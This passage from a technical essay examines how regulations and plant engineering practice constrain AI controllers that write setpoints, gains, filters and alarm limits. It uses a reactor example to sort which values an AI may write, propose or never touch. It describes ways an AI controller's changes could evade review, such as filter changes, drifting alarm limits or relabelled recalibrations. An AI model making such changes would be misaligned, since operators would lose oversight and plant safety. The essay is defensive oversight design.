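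The regulation adds duties for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. Where software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data on those decisions, and the responsible party must keep the data for a year. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the cases that need an outside assessor include safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.

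The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term. An AI controller with frozen weights does not evolve in the usual machine-learning sense, but if it can rewrite the gains of the loops below it, the machine as a whole changes its own behaviour. The words "behaviour or logic" could cover this, but that will remain uncertain until authorities or courts interpret them.

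All machinery, self-evolving or not, must also collect evidence of interventions in its software and of changes to the software or its configuration. Such a log would have helped at Taum Sauk. It would also record an AI controller's changes to gains and alarm limits, if the manufacturer counts those settings as configuration.

The regulation defines "substantial modification" narrowly. The term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Raising a compressor's high-temperature alarm could increase the risk without requiring any of these, so it would probably not be a substantial modification, though it might still breach the rule on hazardous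 settings.

Many process plants will fall only partly under these rules, because the regulation defines machinery as an assembly with a drive system and moving parts. A compressor fits that definition better than a heated vessel with a steam valve does.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

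This definition concerns changes to the AI system, so it again matters where the system ends. If the system is only the model and its software, it can write a new gain into a separate PI loop without being modified itself. The Machinery Regulation mostly avoids this problem because it applies to the whole machine.

In July 2026 a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) give the main dates:

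| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI, including some uses in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |

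Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 come under these duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards (systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline). A plant that installs an AI controller in early 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years if no later change to the controller counts as a substantial modification.

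The amendments also narrow the term "safety component". Orrick reports that AI used only for purposes such as performance or optimisation no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. If an AI controller meant to trim the reactor's steam use can also write the alarm limit, its failure could hurt someone, so its write permissions may matter more than its stated purpose.

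Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the separate treatment of machinery "so concerning" because AI now performs safety functions that mechanical safeguards or people used to perform. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, replies in effect that lawmakers meant to move the obligations, not drop them, but agrees that much depends on what the Commission writes.

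### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a range of future changes at once, by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Congress put this arrangement into law in 2022. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should include a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application each time, though changes outside the plan may need one.

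A plan for the reactor might allow an AI controller to choose gains from 1.5 to 3. The protocol could require the controller to simulate each new gain before using it and reject any that would leave a gain margin below 2. The assessment could explain what happens if a change in the steam supply makes the simulation out of date. The design specification would then include a range of permitted gains, which would remove much of the doubt about whether a new gain counts as a replacement in kind.

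The comparison is imperfect because a device maker usually tests a new version before releasing it, whereas an AI controller might retune the loop every hour while the reactor is running. The protocol would have to run automatically, and the controller must not be able to edit it.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most direct official advice on AI controllers. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries issued the guidance in December 2025. It is voluntary and offers judgements and precautions, not experimental results.

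Its strongest statement, quoted earlier, is that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. The agencies argue that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. More reliable models would weaken this argument, but not the case for keeping control and protection separate.

The agencies' advice on active control is less absolute. They say plants should limit an AI's control of equipment without a person involved, because of safety concerns and delays, and should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The Yokkaichi controller, which moves valves without approval, goes beyond this default but keeps the fallback.

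For AI that is "actively updating control logic", the agencies also recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state as points at which a person steps in. They do not tell plants to forbid such updates. In the reactor, a write could wait for an operator's approval if the new gain is above 3, if two thermometers disagree by more than 1 °C, or if the plant is moving from startup to normal running. The guidance doesn't define control logic, though. The term clearly covers a new program, but it may not cover a new gain or filter constant.

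Two other recommendations would help with any of these writes. Plants should keep a restorable backup of a known good state, and the log should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. An engineer could then find every value the AI had written and put the old ones back.

One of the agencies' suggestions could work against this. They write that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. A detector that retrains on recent data can miss slow drift, so it seems safer to keep the fixed threshold and add the detector alongside it.

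### Four hard cases

Suppose the AI controller writes 1,000 setpoints a day to the reactor, all between 145 and 155 °C. Under the US rule this is ordinary operation, since every value is within the limits. Reviewing each write separately, at 15 minutes per review, would take 250 hours of work a day. But the writes come about every 86 seconds, which is less than three time constants of the quick temperature loop. If each one responds to the latest temperature, the AI may be replacing part of the inner control law while staying within the limits. None of these rules limits how often a setpoint may change or how closely it may follow the measurement. A plant can still address both questions in the review before the AI is installed, if the reviewers raise them.

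A retuned gain is harder to classify. The OSHA-funded list includes process controls, which suggests that raising a gain from 2 to 2.5 needs a review. But if the design specification already allows 1.5 to 3, the same adjustment could count as a replacement in kind. Two plants with identical reactors could therefore treat it differently, depending on how they wrote their documents. A gain of 4 is a change under either reading because it falls outside the reviewed range.

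A change to a filter constant can escape review under the relevant rules. The 3-minute filter described earlier more than halves the operator's time to respond, yet the alarm limit, deadband and delay all keep their approved values, so an audit of those settings would find nothing wrong. If the trip has its own sensor, the safety system hasn't changed either. Because the filter is part of the instrumentation, careful staff would review the new value under management of change, but those who regard filtering as routine maintenance might not. If the reactor counted as machinery, the change would meet the Machinery Regulation's test, because a late alarm could lead to a hazardous situation.

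On paper, every adjustment to an alarm limit, however small, is a change and needs a review. An AI controller that raised the limit by 0.2 °C an hour would need 24 reviews a day, so in practice a plant should not let it adjust the limit this way.

Small changes can add up to a large one even when people approve each step. The US rule requires the plant to update its documents after each change, so the next reviewer may see the raised limit as the starting point. Ten approved rises of 1 °C, one every three months, would bring the reactor's alarm from 160 °C to the 170 °C trip in two and a half years. A careful reviewer would compare the limit with the trip and object well before then, but the rule requires a review of each change's effect on safety, not of the total change from the original value. The employer must revalidate the plant's overall hazard analysis only every five years.

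A letter published by OSHA (1996) raises a similar question about physical alterations. Its writer asked when changes to an existing facility become so extensive that it counts as a new one, and found the rule less clear on this than on replacement in kind. For stored numbers, a plant could settle the question by reviewing each change against the fixed baseline described earlier.

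## How to sort the writable quantities of a plant

An engineer who installs an AI controller has to decide, number by number, what it may write. No single standard provides a procedure for this, but the theory, the accidents and the safety rules together suggest four questions to ask about each quantity:

1. Does the value outlast the controller's run?
2. Which later decision uses it: the controller's, a protective device's or a person's?
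3. Has someone reviewed every value in the permitted range, both alone and in combination with the other quantities?
4. Can its total distance from the baseline grow?

The answers lead to one of three results. The AI controller gets no write access to a value that a protective device uses or that limits the controller itself. It may only propose values for people to approve if it could reach a value or combination that nobody has reviewed, or if nothing caps the total change. Otherwise, it may write values itself. If the values persist, someone also has to decide which ones to restore after switching the AI controller off.

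### Answering the questions

The most direct way to find out whether a value lasts is to disconnect the AI controller on a test system, restart the equipment and see what remains. Manuals can also help. Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer* distinguishes dynamic values, which a device recalculates after a power failure, from static and non-volatile values, which it restores. Changing a static value raises a revision counter and sends an alert, but devices normally don't track changes to non-volatile values, which programs overwrite often. A non-volatile value set by the AI controller can therefore outlast both the controller and a power cut, with no record of the change in the device.

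The alert for static values also has a gap. While a loop is out of service, the counter still rises with each change, but the alert is delayed until the loop returns to service and then identifies only the last value changed. If an AI controller changed the gain, the filter and then the alarm limit during that time, the counter would rise by three but the alert would identify only the alarm limit.

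One value often feeds several decisions, so an engineer has to trace it through the control system to find everything that uses it. The reactor's filter constant, for example, affects the valve, the AI controller's input, the alarm and the operator's display, so it has several of the six kinds of effect described earlier. The engineer should classify such a value by the use that gives the strictest result.

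Imagining the same small write repeated a thousand times helps answer the question about distance. A fixed numerical limit should stop the repeated writes at some point, and the AI controller should not be able to change that limit.

### Why the type of quantity does not settle the matter

It would be simpler to let the AI controller write setpoints and forbid it to write gains. The proportional term, u = K · (r − y), shows why this does not work. If a write changes the setpoint by Δr, the valve command changes by

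Δu = K · Δr

The temperature y does not appear, so the shift is the same in every state of the reactor. Raising the setpoint from 150 to 152 °C opens the valve by 4 points, whether the reactor is at 140 or 160 °C. If a write changes the gain by ΔK instead, the command changes by

Δu = ΔK · (r − y)

When the error is zero, changing the gain has no immediate effect, provided the change is bumpless. (Otherwise the new gain also multiplies the stored integral, and the valve jumps.) Raising the gain from 2 to 7 while the reactor is at its setpoint therefore doesn't move the valve, but 7 is above the oscillation limit of 6.4, so the next disturbance would start a growing oscillation. Someone who judged writes by their immediate effect would approve this dangerous gain and worry about the harmless setpoint change.

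A rule based on type would also forbid raising the gain from 2 to 2.5, even though 2.5 is within the accepted range. But it would permit a setpoint at which steam heats the reactor so strongly that the loop becomes unstable with the gain still at 2.

### The reviewed range as the line

A firmer test is whether the written value keeps behaviour within a range that engineers have reviewed. The gain of 2.5 does, so writing it doesn't need a new review, although it is still functional self-modification. Writing the gain of 7 creates a new behaviour outside that range.

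Drug manufacturers already work under a similar rule. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) defines a "design space", a set of combinations of process settings and material properties that a manufacturer has shown to assure product quality. The manufacturer proposes the space and the regulator approves it. Working inside it "is not considered as a change", so manufacturers can adjust an approved process without asking each time. Moving outside it normally starts a new approval process. The analogy is limited because the rule protects the quality of medicines rather than the safety of plants.

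The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* (2017) distinguishes an approved range from a normal operating range. The normal range describes variation that the manufacturer cannot fully control, and it does not permit deliberate adjustments to the process. Years of reactor temperatures between 147 and 153 °C don't show that anyone has reviewed a setpoint of 153 °C. The same objection applies to software that derives new limits from the most profitable period in a plant's records.

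The entry for a reviewed range also needs to state the conditions the range depends on. The agency notes that a design space may depend on other settings staying constant, and that a manufacturer should reconsider it after moving to another site. For the reactor, the entry might read "gain 1.5 to 3, with an integral time of 10 minutes, no added filter and normal steam pressure".

### The objection from combinations

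Plants usually review one setting at a time, but separate ranges show little about what happens when several values change together. The European Medicines Agency defines a "proven acceptable range" as one that holds while the other parameters stay constant, and its guideline states that a combination of such ranges is not a design space.

The guideline illustrates this with two settings of a machine that prepares powder for tablets. With the first setting at 46, the second may lie between 0 and 1.5. With the second at 0.8, the first may lie between 43 and 54. For varying both together, the guideline gives a rectangle of 44 to 53 by 0 to 1.1, which has 60% of the area of the rectangle formed by the two separate ranges.

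The reactor's alarm has the same problem. As calculated earlier, it must sound by a true 162 °C if the temperature can rise by 2 °C a minute and the operator needs four minutes before the trip. If L is the alarm limit, b the error in the reading and τ the filter constant in minutes, the alarm sounds at a true temperature of about

L − b + 2τ

An alarm limit of 160 °C leaves 2 °C to spare if the reading is correct and unfiltered. An engineer who checked each setting separately would accept a limit of 162 °C, a reading 2 °C too low, or a one-minute filter. With all three, the alarm sounds at 166 °C and the operator has two minutes to respond.

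Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible, because twelve quantities with five values each have about 244 million combinations. *Singularity-Free Spacecraft Attitude Control Using Variable-Speed Control Moment Gyroscopes* (2016) describes a spacecraft controller with 18 varying parameters, which would need 8¹⁸ (about 18 million billion) separate designs at eight values per parameter.

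Engineers can reduce the work in several ways. The agency's questions and answers allow a manufacturer to let one parameter vary while holding those that interact with it at their targets, or to study the interacting parameters together. If the twelve quantities fall into four independent groups of three, 4 · 125 = 500 tests cover the same grid. But the manufacturer has to justify any claim that parameters don't interact, and heat and material flows connect many of the parameters in a plant.

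Another option is to approve a smaller region that is safe in every combination. Sharing the reactor's spare 2 °C equally would allow a limit of up to about 160.7 °C, a reading up to 0.7 °C too low and a filter of up to 20 seconds. This is easy to enforce but rules out some larger changes that would be safe on their own. The plant could instead put the formula into the software and reject any write that takes the result above 162 °C. That permits more settings, provided the temperature can't rise faster than 2 °C a minute.

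The objection defeats a list of independent ranges but not the criterion, which already covers combinations. In practice, it is mainly a reason to give an AI controller few writable quantities. A group that passes the joint review still needs a minimum wait between writes, because switching among gains that are each stable on their own can make a loop unstable.

### The reactor's quantities, sorted

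Suppose engineers have reviewed setpoints from 145 to 155 °C and gains from 1.5 to 3 under the conditions listed above, along with one temporary alarm limit for startup. The trip has its own sensor.

| Quantity | Outlasts the run? | What uses it later | Reviewed? | Can the total grow? | AI controller may |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve position, in a mode that people selected | Not if the mode times out | The process only | Yes, within output limits | No | Write |
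| Setpoint, every 15 minutes | In automatic mode | Loop, deviation alarm | Yes | No, the band stops it | Write |
| Setpoint, every second, following the temperature | Only the last one | Loop, deviation alarm | The values, but not the pattern | The effective gain can | Propose the pattern |
| Gain, 1.5 to 3 | Yes | Loop | Yes | No, the range stops it | Write |
| Scheduled gain | Yes | Loop | Each value, for its own conditions | If the table is writable | Propose table entries |
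| Integral time | Yes | Loop | Only at 10 minutes | Yes | Propose |
| Mode | Usually | Loop, operator | Depends on the mode | No | Propose |
| Weight in the optimiser | Yes | Optimiser | No | Yes | Propose |
| Filter constant | Yes | Loop, AI controller, alarm, display | No | Yes | Propose |
| Sensor offset | Yes | Loop, AI controller, alarm, display | Only after a reference test | Yes | Propose |
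| Temporary alarm limit | Not if it expires | Operator | Yes, for startup | No | Write |
| Permanent alarm limit | Yes | Operator | Only at 160 °C | Yes | Propose |
| Setpoint band | Yes | The check on the AI controller | Only at 145–155 °C | Yes | Do nothing |
| Trip threshold or bypass | Yes | Protective device | Only at 170 °C, with no bypass | Yes | Do nothing |

Several rows would change with more review. For example, an engineer could study filters of up to 10 seconds, which at the fastest rise let the temperature climb only about 0.3 °C further before the alarm sounds, and then let the AI controller choose among them. The last two rows should stay as they are, however much the plant's staff trust the AI controller, because these values limit the damage if that trust is misplaced.

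The scheduled gain is a borderline case because the plant changes it automatically, but by a rule that people wrote. *Adaptive Control: Algorithms, Analysis and Applications*, a textbook, notes that nothing checks whether a gain from the stored table worked, so the method can fail if the relation between the measurements and the process changes. Suppose the reactor's table lists a gain of 3 for low steam pressure and 1.5 for high. The AI controller isn't involved if the measured pressure selects the row, but if the controller could pick any row, it could use 3 at high pressure, where the steam heats twice as strongly and the oscillation limit is 3.2. That would leave almost no margin, even though every number in the table had passed review.

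The speed of the change matters as well. *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics* (2019) gives the equation

dx/dt = A(σ) · x − E(σ) · dσ/dt

where σ is the measurement that selects the gain, x is the distance from the operating point the controller is aiming for, A describes how that distance would shrink by itself, and E is how far the operating point moves when σ changes. With σ constant, the last term is zero and the ordinary design holds. If σ changes quickly, this term can push the process out of the region where the design is valid. A review of the table should therefore include the fastest change in steam pressure that the plant expects.

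The temporary alarm limit is borderline for a different reason. Suppose that during startup a restricted steam supply heats the reactor by at most 1 °C a minute, and engineers have approved an alarm limit of 165 °C for two hours. The operator then has at least five minutes between the alarm and the trip at 170 °C. If the limit stays in place after full steam returns, the reactor can heat twice as fast and the operator may have only two and a half minutes. The AI controller can safely write this limit only if something other than the controller removes it.

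A change to a sensor offset can escape review if it is called recalibration. Hansen and Gammel (2008), in an article on management of change, list new transmitter ranges, alarm settings and control schemes among the changes that need a review, but they exempt the recalibration of instruments. The exemption is reasonable for a technician who checks the sensor against a reference thermometer, but it shouldn't cover an AI controller that has done no such check.

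### Limits anchored to the baseline

Controllers already have settings for limits. The Rockwell Automation block, for example, can clamp the setpoint and set separate limits on how fast it rises and falls. These limits are also stored numbers, so the plant should keep the authoritative copy, with the date and reason for each limit, somewhere the AI controller can't write.

Each new proposal also needs to be compared with all the changes made since the baseline. The NRC requires something similar of US nuclear plants, which must consider both the safety report they last filed and every change made since.

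The main difficulty is maintaining the baseline. According to *Pushing Process Limits Without Compromising Safety*, control systems are not designed to track boundaries other than alarms, and the information is often spread across several databases or kept in paper files. Meanwhile, small improvements push a plant's throughput towards or past its design limits. Someone has to gather the limits, resolve contradictions and repeat the work when the plant changes. Until they do, a fixed limit may also block a controller gain that an ageing process now needs.

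A wrong value can also fall within the limits. In *Operator entered SP errors*, a thread on an Emerson user forum, an engineer reports that operators sometimes mistype a setpoint, usually by misplacing the decimal point, and that limits and ramps don't always prevent an upset. One reply suggests limits that depend on process conditions, or a confirmation prompt for the operator. Condition-dependent limits would apply to AI controllers as well as operators, but a prompt would do little for an AI controller, which could confirm its own value.

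### A cap on total change

A cap can limit the net distance from the baseline or the total size of all the changes. The two differ when changes cancel out. A US nuclear rule, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, uses the total. Plant owners calculate how hot the metal around the fuel would get if the reactor lost its coolant. When they change the calculation model or find an error in it, they must estimate the effect on that temperature. The effect counts as significant if the temperature shifts by more than 50 °F, either at once or as the sum of the absolute sizes of several shifts. The owner must then report it within 30 days, rather than in the annual report, and include a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

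Under this rule, a correction of +30 °F followed by one of −30 °F is significant, although the calculated temperature is back where it began. This makes sense because each effect is an estimate, and the true effects may not cancel even when the estimates do. The rule covers calculations, not plant settings, but the same method could apply to the reactor's sensor offsets. With a cap of 2 °C on the sum, twenty corrections of 0.1 °C in either direction would reach the cap and require a reference test.

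The sum is a poor measure for settings that should change often. If an AI controller raises the gain by 0.1 one hour and lowers it by 0.1 the next, the changes add up to 2.4 in a day, even though the gain stays within the reviewed range. A cap on the sum would constantly trigger reviews of harmless changes, so net distance is a better measure for gains.

### Values that expire

Temporary changes tend to stay in place. Hansen and Gammel list the common failures: nobody removes the change when its authorised period ends, someone removes only part of it, or it becomes permanent without appearing in the plant's documents. Sandia's trainers teach that a temporary change needs the same review as a permanent one, and that staff must afterwards either restore everything exactly as it was or repeat the review.

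Software can do part of this. Emerson's *Alarm Management Solutions for Ovation Automation Technology* describes a screen that lists suppressed alarms with a typed justification and, where applicable, when each will automatically return to service. Remote setpoints already have a timer, but Rosemount's troubleshooting table shows that a timer set too short drops the loop out of remote control even when nothing is wrong.

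The details need testing on the actual equipment. In *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, another thread on the Emerson forum, a user describes the timer as running out when the remote value doesn't change. If a system literally works that way, an AI controller that correctly holds the remote value at 150 °C could lose control of the loop because the value isn't changing.

Gains and filter constants normally have no timer, so the plant would have to program one. Expiry is itself a write, and it can come at a bad time. If a gain drops from 3 to 2 during a large disturbance, the loop responds less strongly just when the reactor needs a strong response. A sensible timer would wait until the control error is small, up to some maximum delay, and alert the operator before changing the value.

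### Comparing live settings with the approved file

Even with good limits, someone may change a value through a route that nobody considered. exida's *Alarm System Auditing and Enforcement* describes software that compares alarm settings in the running control system with those in the master alarm database to find changes that bypassed review. The software can also restore the approved values automatically.

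A check for unapproved changes depends on which file the controller is compared with. One report that exida describes compares it with the engineering workstation's configuration. If an AI controller can write to both, the two can match even when both differ from what people approved.

An alarm has more than ten attributes, but exida explains that network load and licence fees lead plants to check only the most common ones, namely priority, limit and whether the alarm is enabled. With 5,000 alarms, that is 15,000 readings instead of at least 50,000. This routine check would miss a deadband of 15 °C because it doesn't read deadbands. A plant could read the revision counters often and fetch all the settings only where a counter has changed, though this misses changes to any value that the counters don't cover.

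The interval between comparisons should depend on how fast a value can drift. If an AI controller can move an alarm limit by 0.2 °C an hour and the reactor can tolerate a 2 °C change, the comparison has to run at least every ten hours. Restoring approved values automatically shortens the time the plant runs on unapproved ones, but it could also undo a legitimate emergency change, so the approved file has to include temporary values and their end times.

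### One named writer for each quantity

If an operator, an optimiser and an AI controller can all write the same setpoint, nobody can be sure whose value is in force, and each may respond to the others' changes as if they were disturbances. In the Rockwell Automation block, the setpoint, the valve output and the loop mode can each belong to the operator, a program or an external source. A plant could give the reactor's setpoint to the AI controller and keep the mode with the operator, who could then take the loop back at any time.

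By default, ownership follows whoever has command of the loop, so an engineer has to set up exclusive ownership. "External" is a category that two programs might share, so it may not identify a single program. The ownership settings don't cover gains or filters, which need access rights set elsewhere. Exclusive ownership can also slow people down. An operator who sees a bad setpoint may have to take command before correcting it, so operators should practise that step.

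### Protective sensors out of reach

All these measures depend on someone having anticipated the problem, so the plant also needs a protection that works when they fail. For the reactor, this is the separate trip described earlier, which the AI controller has no way to write to. The AI controller should also be unable to change the maintenance schedule, since Hansen and Gammel include the frequency of testing and calibration among the changes that need review. A trip that nobody has tested for five years may no longer work, even if its threshold is still 170 °C.

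Fixed checks like Schall's follow the same principle of independent protection. They reduce capability somewhat, because they will reject good actions that their rules don't provide for.

A separate trip needs its own equipment, calibration and testing, and it can shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong. At Taum Sauk, people cited false trips as their reason for weakening the protection. If the reactor's trip acts falsely, an AI controller may correctly diagnose a faulty sensor and still have to wait for a technician. The production lost during that wait is part of the cost of keeping the sensor out of the AI controller's reach.
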